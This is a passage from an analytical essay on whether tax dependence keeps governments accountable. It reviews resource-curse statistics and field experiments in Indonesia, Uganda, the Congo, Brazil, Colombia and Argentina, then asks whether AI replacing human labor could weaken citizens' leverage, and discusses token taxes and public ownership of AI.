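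This result is stronger evidence than a simple contrast between Norway and Nigeria because the comparison countries had matching histories. But countries with strong democracies before oil usually had working tax systems too, so the result cannot show whether democracy or taxation protected them. The result could also miss a modest loss of accountability in a country near the top of the index, as Norway's constant Polity score could.

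### The regression that would test the claim

Prichard and colleagues and Khan both include taxes and rents in one equation, but neither tests whether taxes reduce the harm that rents do. A direct test would add an interaction term, which multiplies the two together:

democracy = a + b × rent + c × tax + d × (rent × tax) + controls.

Rent is resource revenue as a share of GDP, and tax is the tax rate on the non-resource economy. The effect of one more unit of rent on a country's democracy score is b + d × tax. If the claim is right, b is negative and d is positive. Suppose, for illustration, that b is −2 and d is 0.05. An extra 1% of GDP in rent would lower the score by 1.5 points if the country taxed its non-resource economy at 10%, but by only 0.5 points at 30%. If d were zero, rent would have the same effect at any tax rate.

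Tax reliance already includes a kind of interaction between taxes and rents, because extra taxes raise it more when rents are large. But using it fixes the form of that interaction in advance, so researchers cannot check from the data whether that form is right.

Even with the interaction term, a regression could easily be misleading, because democracies may choose to tax more and recycled rent inflates measured tax revenue. The best remedy would be to measure the tax rate before the oil money arrived. The regression would also need a second interaction, between rent and the strength of democracy before the oil. If taxes still had an effect after this was added, that effect would be at least partly independent of the older institutions; otherwise, those institutions would be the better explanation.

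To separate the effects of democracy and taxation, researchers need countries that had one without the other before they became rich in resources. Botswana had elections and little tax when its diamond revenue began, and Timor-Leste was in a similar position with oil. Researchers also need autocracies that had effective tax systems before their resource wealth. Few countries of either kind exist, and detecting interactions takes more data than detecting main effects. In a comparison of four equal groups, an interaction takes four times as many observations to detect as a main effect of the same size.

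Researchers could test the income version of the claim by replacing the tax rate with the share of households whose income does not depend on public pay, transfers or the spending of resource money. This share is closer to what the income version claims than any tax statistic, but few countries publish it.

### Few cases with very high rents

Few countries rely on rents for nearly all their revenue, so estimates for this group are imprecise. In Prichard and colleagues' data, only 18 countries averaged at least 13% of GDP in non-tax revenue. Two of them, Botswana and Timor-Leste, were democracies, compared with half of all developing countries. If the 18 were independent cases, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of democracy would run from about 1% to 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because many of them are neighbours with similar histories.

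For countries with very high rents, regression estimates extend a pattern that comes mostly from countries with lower rents. Prichard and colleagues calculate that non-tax revenue of 43% of GDP, Angola's level in 2008, would lower the democracy score by almost 90 points in the long run. The same linear estimate implies that revenue of 60% of GDP, the highest in their data, would lower the score by about 130 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The relationship must therefore stop being linear at some level of revenue, but the data contain too few countries to show what that level is, or whether it is lower for established democracies.

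Timor-Leste is almost the only established democracy with rents this high. It stayed democratic for the 15 years from 2008 to 2022, while its oil fund paid for most government spending. That record is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a high risk of breakdown. With a yearly risk as high as 18%, a democracy would still have a 5% chance of lasting 15 years, even though it would more likely than not fail within four.

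## What experiments and local comparisons show

Researchers can avoid many of the problems of cross-country statistics by studying a single country, where the constitution and national history stay the same. They can change where public money comes from, or find places where it changed for reasons unrelated to politics. These studies mostly favour the revenue version of the claim, though the effects on citizens are small. Some also suggest that people can care as much about oil money as about their own taxes.

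### A simulated tax in Indonesia

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013) describes an experiment with 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages in Blora, a poor farming district on Java that expected a windfall from a large oil and gas field. The experiment took place in the months before the 2010 election for district head. The central government supplied most of the district's budget, and only 3% of households paid income tax, though nearly all paid small charges for streetlights and property.

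Canvassers visited people at home and paid them about half a day's farm wage for their time. People in the windfall group received 10,000 rupiah, about one dollar, and kept it. Those in the tax group received 14,000 and gave back 4,000 as a simulated district tax. The canvasser then used 10,000 rupiah to represent the district's income per person. For the windfall group, 8,000 stood for central transfers, resource revenue and other windfalls. For the tax group, 4,000 was the tax they had just paid and 6,000 came from other sources. Both groups ended with the same amount of money and the same information about the budget's size, so neither factor could explain a difference in their answers.

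| | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about how the district spends its budget | 76% | 81% |
| Returned a postcard about the district's performance | 79% | 78% |
| Average guess at the share of district revenue that comes from taxes | 10% | 38% |
| Thought the budget belonged to citizens | 77% | 80% |
| Thought the budget was relevant to their daily lives | 84% | 89% |
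| Thought people had the power to get the district to do what they want | 78% | 76% |

The differences in the postcard and power rows are small enough to be due to chance. Only the postcard tested what people would do rather than what they told a canvasser. They had a day to take it to a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away, and could use it either to ask for better government or to express satisfaction. Paying the tax did not make people more likely to return the postcard, but it made the replies more critical among people who had received no information about spending.

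The answers about power are the hardest to reconcile with tax bargaining theory. The tax group had a stronger motive to watch the government, and its estimate of the share of district revenue that came from taxpayers was nearly four times the windfall group's. Yet the tax group felt no more able to influence the district.

Half of each group also learned how the district had actually spent its money. About 30% had gone to services and programmes for citizens, but people had guessed about 55%. Learning this raised the share who wanted to know more about the budget by 7 points in the windfall group and 8 in the tax group, a larger effect than the tax had. It also made the windfall group as dissatisfied as the tax group. In a district that depends on transfers, publishing the accounts might therefore increase scrutiny at least as much as taxing people would.

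*Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, records that a 2022 reanalysis of the original data reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment itself.

The size of the effect may help to explain Botswana's record. In Blora, a 28-point gap in the share of revenue that people believed came from taxes went with a 5-point gap in interest in the budget. Between 1980 and 1985, the share of Botswana's revenue from income tax outside mining fell by 25 points. At the Blora rate, this would have reduced the share of people interested in the budget by less than 5 points, and only if they had noticed the change. A real effect of that size could have no visible influence on elections. But one short visit is a poor guide to what happens over decades, so the calculation shows only that the experiment's result is consistent with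 Botswana's record.

### Losing money and feeling that it is yours

Taxes might make people more demanding because of loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Martin (2016) builds a theory on this in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*. Suppose people feel a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. A woman pays 10 in tax and gets services worth 6 in return, so she is 4 below where she started. If an official steals one more unit, she feels it as 2. If the 10 had come from oil, the same services would have left her 6 ahead, and the same theft would feel like 1.

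In the theory, a tax makes people more alert only while they get back less than they pay. Adults in Guyana who receive more in cash grants than they pay in income tax would be no more alert than people who pay nothing. People may also get used to a tax. An employee who has never seen the money her employer deducts may treat her take-home pay as her starting point and feel no loss. This matters for Norway, where employers have deducted income tax from wages for generations.

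Martin tested the theory in 2012–13 with 371 residents of Kampala, Uganda. They played a game in which a leader chose how much of a group fund to share, and citizens could punish a leader who kept too much. Some citizens first had to pay a tax into the fund. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*, the smallest share that taxed players would accept was 13% higher than for untaxed players. It was 30% higher among wage-earning men, who pay the most tax in Uganda. The larger effect among these men counts somewhat against the idea that people stop noticing a tax as they get used to it.

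Another version of the game included an observer who paid no tax and had no stake in the fund. If people punish leaders because misusing taxes seems especially unfair, the observer should also punish more when the citizen has paid a tax. If people punish because they have lost money themselves, the citizen's tax should make no difference to the observer. Martin takes the results as support for the second explanation, loss aversion.

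Paler looked for a similar sense of loss in Blora by offering people gambles, since someone who has just lost 4,000 rupiah should take more risk to win it back. The two groups were equally willing to gamble for a gain. She concludes that the tax worked mainly by changing how much of the budget people thought came from taxpayers, which made them feel it was theirs. But the canvasser had given them the 4,000 rupiah only minutes before taking it away, and money they had earned might be harder to part with. Everyone in the tax group also received both the payment treatment and the revenue figures, so the experiment could not separate their effects directly.

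If accountability depends on people feeling that public money is theirs, a government might create that feeling without collecting taxes. De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue in *Owning It* that people with this sense of ownership expect more from the government and want to express their anger when it fails them. In games in Uganda and Ghana, and in a nationally representative survey experiment in Uganda, a stronger sense of ownership was linked to stronger demands for accountability.

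De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues ran identical experiments on representative samples in Ghana and Uganda, reported in *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes*. They asked people to sign petitions and give money in support of scrutinising government spending from taxes, oil or foreign aid. Roughly half agreed for each source, and taxes did not prompt more people to act than oil or aid did, according to the same team's *Taxation without Representation*.

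The authors suggest Ghanaians and Ugandans feel that they own all public revenue, and that VAT hides how much tax they pay. Other experiments in Uganda support the point about VAT. Taxes hidden in prices gave people little sense of owning the budget and made them less willing to punish leaders, and many Ugandans did not know they were paying even very common hidden taxes. If this holds elsewhere, a government that relies heavily on VAT, as Chile's does, can come to depend more on taxes without facing more scrutiny.

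The studies disagree less than they seem to. People became more demanding in Kampala, where they lost money, and in Blora, where they handed some over. The people in Ghana and Uganda only heard where the money came from. Paying even a token tax may therefore make people more demanding in a way that hearing about the source of the money does not.

The Ghanaian and Ugandan results weaken the revenue version, because half of the participants acted to protect oil money. They also fit with Norwegians arguing about the oil fund and students in Dili stopping their parliament from buying cars. But owning the oil money cannot give people something to withhold from the government, as Kuwaitis found when the emir closed their assembly.

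### A real tax campaign in Kananga

The strongest experiment on citizens used a real tax in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Before 2016, most residents had never appeared in a state register or received a demand for a formal tax. That year the provincial government sent collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods to register homes and ask for property tax. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared 356 neighbourhoods with and without the campaign.

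Only 0.1% of owners paid where no collectors went, compared with 11.6% where they did. People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, a 31% increase that implies a rate of about 16% elsewhere. To take part, the average person spent money and time worth about a day's household income, and people in taxed neighbourhoods spent 43% more than people elsewhere.

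If the campaign had changed only the behaviour of those who paid, it would have had to lead more than two in five of them to start taking part. That seems too many, so some people who refused the tax probably also responded. A collector's visit may have shown them that the government was now active in their street and worth talking to. Weigel found that people in taxed neighbourhoods thought the province collected more money, lost less of it to theft and had a greater duty to provide services. These more favourable views of the government are hard to explain by anger over lost money.

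This fits part of the tax bargaining argument, because the state's attempt to collect revenue led people to seek a say. It is less clear that they got one, since officials don't have to act on what they hear at meetings. ICTD points out that the campaign was many citizens' first encounter with the tax, so the study cannot show whether people keep participating once they are used to paying. The argument about countries such as Norway depends on the effects of decades of taxation.

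The response also had no effect on who governed the country. President Joseph Kabila stayed in office for two years after his last constitutional term ended in December 2016, and attending town hall meetings in Kananga could not have removed him.

### What mayors do with taxes and windfalls

Closer scrutiny by citizens matters only if it changes how officials behave. Researchers can test this in Brazil and Colombia because each country's municipalities elect mayors under the same national laws but receive very different mixes of taxes, grants and oil royalties.

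Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely*, studied a Brazilian programme that helps municipalities improve their tax offices. Municipalities joined at different times, so she could compare those that had joined with those that had not yet joined. Local tax revenue rose, and municipalities used the increase for more and better school buildings and equipment. Extra grants, which mayors were just as free to spend, had no effect on any measure of local public infrastructure.

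The grants largely consist of taxes that Brazilians have paid to the federal government, so the difference cannot be that citizens paid for one and not the other. In a 2012 version of the study, Gadenne's explanation is that residents know roughly what they pay in local tax but not what the mayor receives in grants, so a mayor can keep more of a grant without anyone noticing. Paler's results fit this explanation, because villagers who learned how the district spent its windfall were as critical as those who had paid.

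However, mayors chose whether and when to join the programme. A mayor who wants a better tax office may also want better schools, and a better-run administration may spend all its money more carefully.

A comparison from Colombia depends less on mayors' choices. In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared increases in property tax revenue, which came from updates to the official land register that raised taxable values, with changes in oil royalties, which rise and fall with the world oil price. Tax revenue did more for education, health and water than the same amount of royalties, even though the law earmarked royalties for those purposes.

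Part of this gap may reflect how steady the money is, regardless of its source. A mayor who expects royalties to fall with the next drop in the oil price has good reason not to hire teachers, while higher property values bring in extra tax revenue every year. Researchers would need to compare taxes with equally reliable windfalls to rule out this explanation.

Some oil money may also be stolen, which unstable revenue does not explain. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) found that Brazilian municipalities with more oil received more revenue, mainly royalties from the state-controlled company Petrobras, and reported spending more on public services. But household surveys and administrative records showed smaller improvements than the reported spending implied, if any. A 2009 version of the paper also used news media and federal police reports, and found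 more allegations of illegal activity by mayors where oil output was very large.

Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013), in *The Political Resource Curse*, studied federal grants that jump at fixed population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold receives noticeably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. Larger grants led to less educated candidates for mayor and more corruption. A 10% increase raised the share of towns where auditors found corruption by about 5 percentage points on a broad definition and about 7 on a narrow one. According to Todesco's summary of an earlier version, mayors were also more likely to win re-election, even when they stole more.

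Brollo and colleagues found that grants made towns more corrupt, as in a resource curse, although no natural resource was involved. But they did not compare grants with taxes, so a town that suddenly collected more tax might also have become more corrupt. They also accept that residents may gain from the grants. VoxEU's *The political resource curse* cites a study by Litschig in which extra federal funds improved education in Brazilian towns, and suggests that such benefits can accompany worse local institutions. Litschig's result seems to conflict with Gadenne's, although school results and school buildings are different measures.

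Researchers have recently studied whether windfalls also change how hard municipalities tax. Colombia's 2012 reform took royalties away from the municipalities that produced oil and minerals and spread them more widely. *Avoiding a natural resource curse*, a 2023 study of 1,078 municipalities, found that producing municipalities with more efficient administrations made more effort to collect their own revenue. *Spreading Jam Across the National Toast* (Álvarez, Castañeda and Hofstetter, 2025) uses the same reform to study how tax collection responds to rises and falls in royalties.

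If countries escape the resource curse because they have a capable tax office, a government that neglects its own during a boom may be unable to rebuild it when the resource money stops.

### Argentina's provinces

Argentina's provinces have their own constitutions, governors and legislatures, so some can be more democratic than others. The federal government favours poor and thinly populated provinces when it shares out tax money, and some of these collect very little themselves. Gervasoni's *A Rentier Theory of Subnational Regimes* (2010) argues that politicians have turned these provinces into rentier states without oil. Gervasoni surveyed experts on each of the 24 provinces and found that less democratic government was more likely where transfers were large and local taxes negligible.

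Of the local evidence, this comes closest to testing whether accountable government survives, but it also has the weakest design. There are only 24 provinces, and the transfers were not randomly assigned. The poor, sparsely populated provinces that gain most from the system may have had powerful ruling families before the money came, as Kuwait did.

Later work finds that the effect depends on who controls the money within a province. *Fiscal Origins of Subnational Democracy* compares Tierra del Fuego and Santa Cruz, which receive the largest transfers, and uses data on other provinces over time. The advantage that transfers give the governing party shrinks and eventually disappears as provincial rules pass more of the money to municipalities, because mayors then have the means to challenge the governor. *Blessing and Curse* similarly argues that the rules for sharing oil and gas money among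 levels of government affect how competitive provincial politics is.

The revenue version leaves out whether a governor must share the rent. A governor who does faces rivals with budgets of their own, even if nobody pays any tax. The Argentine results suggest that dividing control of rent can protect political competition when taxes don't fund the government.

### From local to national government

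National institutions can check mayors and governors. Brollo and colleagues could measure corruption because Brazil's federal government audits randomly chosen municipalities, and Caselli and Michaels could use federal police records. In Argentina, Gildo Insfrán has governed Formosa, a province that depends mainly on transfers, since 1995. In December 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the province's constitution could not allow unlimited re-election. A national government that depends on oil has no auditor or court above it, and it also commands the army. Local studies may therefore understate how much windfalls harm national accountability.

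They could also overstate it. National politics gets more news coverage than district budgets do, and the price of copper or oil is public knowledge in a country that depends on it. Misuse of a national oil fund with published accounts may be harder to hide than a Brazilian mayor's misuse of a grant.

On balance, the local evidence supports a modest form of the revenue version. Taxing people, or even asking them to pay, makes some of them more attentive, and local governments in Brazil and Colombia spend tax revenue better than windfalls. The studies do not show that governments stay accountable because they need the money. The gains in Blora came from a feeling of ownership, those in Kananga probably came partly from people who never paid, and Gadenne's explanation depends on what residents know about the budget. A state could try to produce each of these effects by publishing its accounts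 or explaining its oil fund well, at least while it has a reason to want scrutiny.

None of these studies can test the labor version, because none changed how much a government needed its people's work. Blora's two groups of villagers lived under the same district government, which needed the same teachers and clerks whichever board the canvasser showed them. A Brazilian mayor with twice the royalties still has to hire people to run the schools and clinics, and may hire more of them. Testing the labor version would require a town that could deliver its services and keep order without its residents' work, and no windfall has yet made that possible.

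## If AI rather than people earned most income

No windfall has yet let a government do without its people's work, but advanced AI might. Two works from 2025 use the example of rentier states to argue that people would then lose their influence over governments.

### The two arguments

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give two reasons why governments and companies look after ordinary people. People earn money for them, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten their hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on taxes gains from schools, roads, fair courts and free speech, because these make its citizens more productive. Productive citizens can then demand more from it.

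Drago and Laine think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do almost any job as well as a person, would resemble oil more than the plough or the steam engine. It would need immense capital, and a few companies and states would probably control it. If it did most jobs more cheaply than people, employers would stop hiring them, and governments would collect their revenue from companies that make or use AI. Spending on schools would no longer raise tax revenue. A government that taxed AI heavily to support its people might also fall behind rivals that did not. They expect the resulting curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because AI could replace soldiers and officials as well as workers.

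*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without a sudden leap in AI or a plot. It argues that states serve people partly because people vote, and partly because states need people to work, pay taxes and enforce the law. Each state would have reasons to replace people with AI in one role after another, because AI could cut costs and help the state keep up with its rivals, and AI officials would not build power bases of their own.

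The security forces matter most in this argument. Soldiers come from the population, so a government that treats the population too badly risks a coup, and any soldier can refuse an order. Automated forces would weaken both checks. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and interpret existing ones. Citizens would then find it hard to understand the government's decisions, let alone change them.

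Both works combine the revenue, income and labor versions of the claim about Norway, Botswana and Chile. The revenue version is the weakest, since Botswana and Timor-Leste kept holding real elections while collecting little tax from their citizens. Neither country is a test of the labor version, because both governments still needed citizens as teachers, clerks and police.

### How the two works use the cases

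Drago and Laine count Norway as a rentier state, although by their own figures oil supplies only about 30% of its revenue. They credit its success to "excellent governance alone", but Norway also met their other condition for escaping the curse, a diverse economy built around people's work, which it still taxes heavily. Its success is therefore not evidence that good government is enough once a state stops needing taxpayers. Botswana in the 1980s, which they do not discuss, is better evidence for that.

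Their main example of failure is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where they put mining at about a third of state revenue. Norway's share is almost the same, so the share cannot explain why Norway is rich and democratic while the Congo is poor and badly governed. The comparison also weakens their proposed warning sign, which is that a state's revenue starts to look more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia or the Congo than that of the average rich country.

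Drago and Laine also link Saudi Arabia's effort to diversify its economy to its reforms in the treatment of women. This may be a case of a ruler investing in people because he needs their work. But Saudis still cannot vote their rulers out, so the example concerns living conditions rather than accountability.

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states only as an illustration. They rely more on Tilly's history of European states, which Boucoyannis disputes. They also argue that the need to educate workers helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. South Korea's government needed its workers and taxpayers throughout that time, so dependence on people can take decades to produce accountability. Losing that dependence might take as long to do damage, or much less time if a government could automate its police.

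*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the comparison with oil states and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. A government funded by AI profits might, like Oman's, keep people comfortable without giving them any say in how they are governed.

### What governments live on now

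The table shows shares of total tax revenue in 2023, the latest year with final figures for all 38 OECD members. The shares are calculated from the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025).

| | OECD average | United States | Ireland | Norway | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 24% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 9% |
| Social contributions | 26% | 24% | 16% | 22% | 6% |
| VAT and other taxes on consumption | 31% | 17% | 26% | 23% | 54% |
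| Taxes on company profits | 12% | 9% | 22% | 29% | 25% |
| Property and other taxes | 8% | 11% | 6% | 3% | 6% |

Most of Norway's company tax comes from oil companies, and part of Chile's comes from mines. Across the OECD, about half of tax revenue comes from people's work, according to The Irish Times' *Taxes on wages hit decade high across OECD countries* (2026). Income tax also covers pensions and investments, but employees' pay was the largest source of income tax revenue in all 29 countries that the OECD (2025) examined.

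AI has not visibly changed this mix. Labor's share of tax revenue in the European Union rose from 51.1% to 51.5% in 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU tax revenue hits €7.1 trillion as labour taxes drive growth*, 2026). Total taxes and social contributions in the EU rose from 40.2% of GDP in 2024 to 40.7% in 2025 (Cyprus Mail, *Cyprus tax-to-GDP ratio edges higher but remains below EU average*, 2026). Real wages rose in 35 of the 38 OECD countries in 2025, according to Regfollower.

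The OECD's *Tax revenue context* gives preliminary figures for 43 countries in 2024. Income tax grew as a share of GDP in 33 of them and shrank in 6, while company tax grew in 17 and shrank in 22. If AI were already moving income from workers to companies on a large scale, company tax should be growing faster instead. These figures would not show a change that began in 2026, however, and Irwin and colleagues cite early signs that young workers in jobs exposed to AI are doing worse.

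Company tax averaged 17.3% of tax revenue across 135 countries and territories in 2023, up from 12.3% in 2000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Most of that period came before companies used AI widely, so AI cannot explain much of the rise.

Ireland gives some idea of how a rich democracy behaves when a few technology companies pay much of its tax. Company tax supplied almost €33 billion of Ireland's €137 billion in tax revenue in 2025, about 24%, and had grown nearly fivefold since 2015, according to The Irish Times' *State's total tax revenue has doubled since 2015* (2026). In the first eleven months of 2026 it raised €34.7 billion, compared with €36.3 billion from income tax, according to the newspaper's *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn as new top-up rate feeds through* (2026). Apple and Microsoft pay the most. The country's fiscal watchdog warned that the government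 was using too much of this money for everyday spending, and that it would run a deficit of almost €11 billion without the excess company tax.

The warning resembles Norwegian complaints about easy money from the oil fund. But Irish income tax and VAT were growing too, and almost 2.9 million people had jobs. The companies' money has added to people's taxes rather than replacing them, so Ireland is not an example of a government that no longer needs its workers.

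### If wages shrank

Suppose taxes raise 34% of GDP, half of it from labor, and wages are 60% of GDP, about the American level that Kulveit and colleagues cite. The average tax rate on wages is then about 28%. If AI cut wages to 10% of GDP and the rate stayed the same, labor taxes would raise less than 3% of GDP instead of 17%, and the government would be short by about 14% of GDP.

The government could fill the gap by applying the same 28% tax to the income that had moved from wages to profits. Company taxes would then rise from about 4% of GDP to about 18%, or 53% of all tax revenue. Minerals supplied about the same share in Botswana in 1990. If the government taxed the additional profits at only 15%, the global minimum rate for multinationals, it would still lose about a fifth of its revenue.

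Higher tax rates on the remaining wages could not make up the difference. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labor taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

maximum = s ÷ (1 + ε × s)

Here s is labor's share of GDP, and ε measures how much taxable work people give up when taxes rise. If ε is 1, a wage tax can raise at most 37.5% of GDP when wages are 60% of GDP, but only about 9% when wages are 10%. Once wages fall to about a fifth of GDP, no wage tax rate could raise the 17% in the example.

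### How AI profits differ from oil rent

| | Typical oil state | Economy run mainly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Mostly abroad | At home and abroad |
| Owner of the source | Usually the state | Private companies, mostly American or Chinese |
| How long it lasts | Until the oil runs out | The technology lasts, but profits might not |
| Soldiers, officials and workers | Needed, though some can be foreign | Perhaps few |

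An oil state can sell its oil even if its own people are too poor to buy anything. AI companies also sell to people at home, directly or through other firms, and household spending is about 70% of US GDP. These companies would therefore lose customers if there were mass unemployment. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe research by Falk and Tsoukalas on this problem. A firm that lays off staff saves all of their wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, so firms may automate more than is good for them as a group.

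Companies might therefore support cash payments to the public. But Drago and Laine think much of the economy could eventually consist of companies and governments selling to one another. Even if households remained the main customers, they would be spending money somebody had given them. As with recycled rent, the VAT they paid would make the government look more dependent on them than it was.

A larger difference is that private companies own most advanced AI, whereas Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy only after governments had nationalised it. As long as the companies keep the profits, ministers have no windfall to spend on patronage or repression. On the other hand, AI profits would mostly belong to the rich already, so they could not ease wealthy people's fear of voters as Dunning argues oil money can. Voters who wanted a share would have to take it from the owners, who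 would then have more reason to fear elections.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that AI companies could become political powers themselves. If most firms and public services in a country needed an AI company's systems, the company could punish the country by cutting it off. Carvalho presents this as part of an unlikely worst case, which assumes that a few companies stay far ahead of the rest.

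Drago and Laine argue that a government living on AI would have little reason to diversify its economy, because AI, unlike oil, does not run out. But the profits from AI could still disappear. If many companies offered equally good AI, competition would push prices down towards cost, and the gains would go to users. Wages could still collapse, and the government would have no large AI rent to replace the lost taxes.

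The most important difference is that oil states have still needed people's work. Every oil state, even Kuwait with its mostly foreign workforce, has needed human guards and officials who could refuse orders. If AI systems and robots could do all of these people's work, a government would lose a reason for restraint that even the richest oil rulers have had.

### Taxes on companies

One objection to this argument is that governments would still tax companies, so they would still need some taxpayers to agree. Drago and Laine accept that company taxes would continue. Tax bargaining theory predicts that these taxes would give a say to whoever can withhold the money. An oil company cannot move its oilfield, but an AI company can move the ownership of its models, and perhaps its computing, to a low-tax country. AI companies might therefore gain more influence over governments than oil companies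 did, and people without taxable income would gain none.

Many governments might collect little tax on AI income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model to compare a country that owns AI, such as the United States, with one that licenses it from abroad, such as the United Kingdom. In the country that licenses AI, the AI rent leaves as a licence fee before it becomes local profit. Taxes on company profits, robots and computing therefore mostly miss it in the model, while a levy on the AI company's local revenue or a tax on the outgoing fee can reach it. These results are not forecasts and depend on assumptions such as an AI rent of about an eighth of output, which could double if AI companies gain pricing power.

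The objection is right about revenue in countries that own AI companies, but doubtful elsewhere. It does not answer the concern about accountability in either group.

### Voters

A stronger objection is that people would still have the vote. A majority without wages would have good reason to elect politicians who promised to tax AI, much as Norwegians have voted to spend oil money on public services. Voters in Timor-Leste have repeatedly removed governments funded by oil, so people who lose their bargaining power as taxpayers do not necessarily lose the power to vote a government out.

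Those elections worked because the losers left office, and they left partly because they needed other people's cooperation to stay. In the simple model of a ruler's choice, a ruler gains 0.405 by abolishing parliament. In the shrunken-wage example, labor taxes are about 8% of revenue, so he would lose only about 0.09 if other taxes continued. Parliament would be safe only if he also expected to lose at least 0.32 through strikes, mutinies and lost trust. Botswana's rulers faced almost the same calculation in the 1980s, but they would have needed citizens to carry out the decision, and a ruler with loyal machines might not.

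The vote could also lose much of its value even if elections continued. Kulveit and colleagues expect this if officials can no longer explain decisions that AI systems make. Nauru's voters had a milder version of this problem because they knew little about what politicians were doing with the public's savings. Carvalho goes further and argues that elites who no longer needed the public would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education. But voters who still controlled the police and the courts could stop them.

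### Too many differences

Sceptics can also reasonably object that oil states differ too much from rich democracies to be a reliable basis for forecasts. Saudi Arabia was an autocracy before the oil money came, so it is poor evidence about the future of France. Masi and Ricciuti found no lasting damage from oil where democracy had been strong.

But the same differences make that finding less reassuring. The strong democracies in the data all still taxed their people and needed their work, and none had machines that could replace its police. The statistics on oil therefore support the modest conclusion that old democracies can absorb a large new source of revenue while they still depend on their citizens for taxes, work and policing. They cannot show what would happen if AI ended that dependence.

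### Token taxes

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that an AI model reads or writes. AI companies often charge by the token, and Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of that charge. The company that supplies the computing power would check the number of tokens. If it could not, it would apply an average rate, and if that also failed, auditors would inspect the AI system. The revenue would go to the country where people use the AI, which would help countries that have no AI companies.

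Irwin and colleagues would exempt businesses from the tax when they use AI to produce something else, to avoid discouraging investment. The tax would then fall on what consumers buy, so it would mostly miss AI that does the work of employees. They also list models that users run on their own computers as an unsolved problem.

Wossnig describes several American proposals from 2026. The investor Mark Cuban suggested a federal charge per token, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a 3% levy on revenue from AI use. Critics of a per-token charge reply that AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens and could use fewer. One critic, Dave Friedman, adds that token prices have been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge could soon exceed the price. A percentage tax avoids this problem, but it would raise less money as prices fell unless people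 used far more AI.

Wossnig says token taxes mostly miss foreign AI profits, while Irwin and colleagues recommend them partly because they reach foreign companies. The disagreement may be mostly about design, since a percentage tax on local sales is close to the revenue levy Wossnig favours.

A token tax could replace some lost income, but it would not give citizens bargaining power. AI companies would pay the tax, and the government would decide how to use the money. If the companies passed the tax on to consumers, consumers would increasingly be paying it with money the government had given them.

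### Public ownership

Other proposals would give the public a share in AI companies. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by the American senator Bernie Sanders that would start a sovereign wealth fund with a one-time tax paid in company shares. They also describe the American Equity Fund, which OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, proposed to spread the gains from owning AI. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) suggest that firms receiving major public research grants, computing or contracts should give 1 to 5% of their shares to a public fund that pays citizens a dividend.

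Small public stakes in AI companies would not replace labor taxes. If AI profits were a quarter of GDP, a 5% stake would entitle the public to at most 1.25% of GDP, compared with the 17% that labor taxes raise in the earlier example. Even a 50% stake would bring in only 12.5%.

Whether ownership would restore people's leverage depends on who holds the shares. If ministers control the fund and its payments, people depend on ministers. Kulveit and colleagues make this objection to redistribution in general, because citizens would rely on the state for income after losing their own economic power over it. Public payments have not stopped Norwegians from speaking out, but their government still needs many of them as workers.

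If each person owned shares that no minister could cancel, they would come closer to the independent livelihood that the income version requires. Experiments on ownership in Uganda suggest that they might also watch the companies and the government more closely. But they would still need courts and police willing to protect their property from a government that wanted it.

None of these measures would make the government need people's work again. Drago and Laine therefore also want developers to build AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them, and to spread control of it widely. Employers would have to find such AI worthwhile, which becomes less likely as AI alone becomes cheaper and better than a person using AI. A rule that people must command the police and the army would preserve part of the labor version's protection at a smaller economic cost, though states that feared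 a rival's automated forces would be tempted to abandon it.

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass such laws before they lose the incentive to do so. Workers and taxpayers can still put pressure on governments, so they have a better chance of winning good terms now. But the terms would have to outlast that pressure, and the control over taxes that Castile's cities won from their king did not last.
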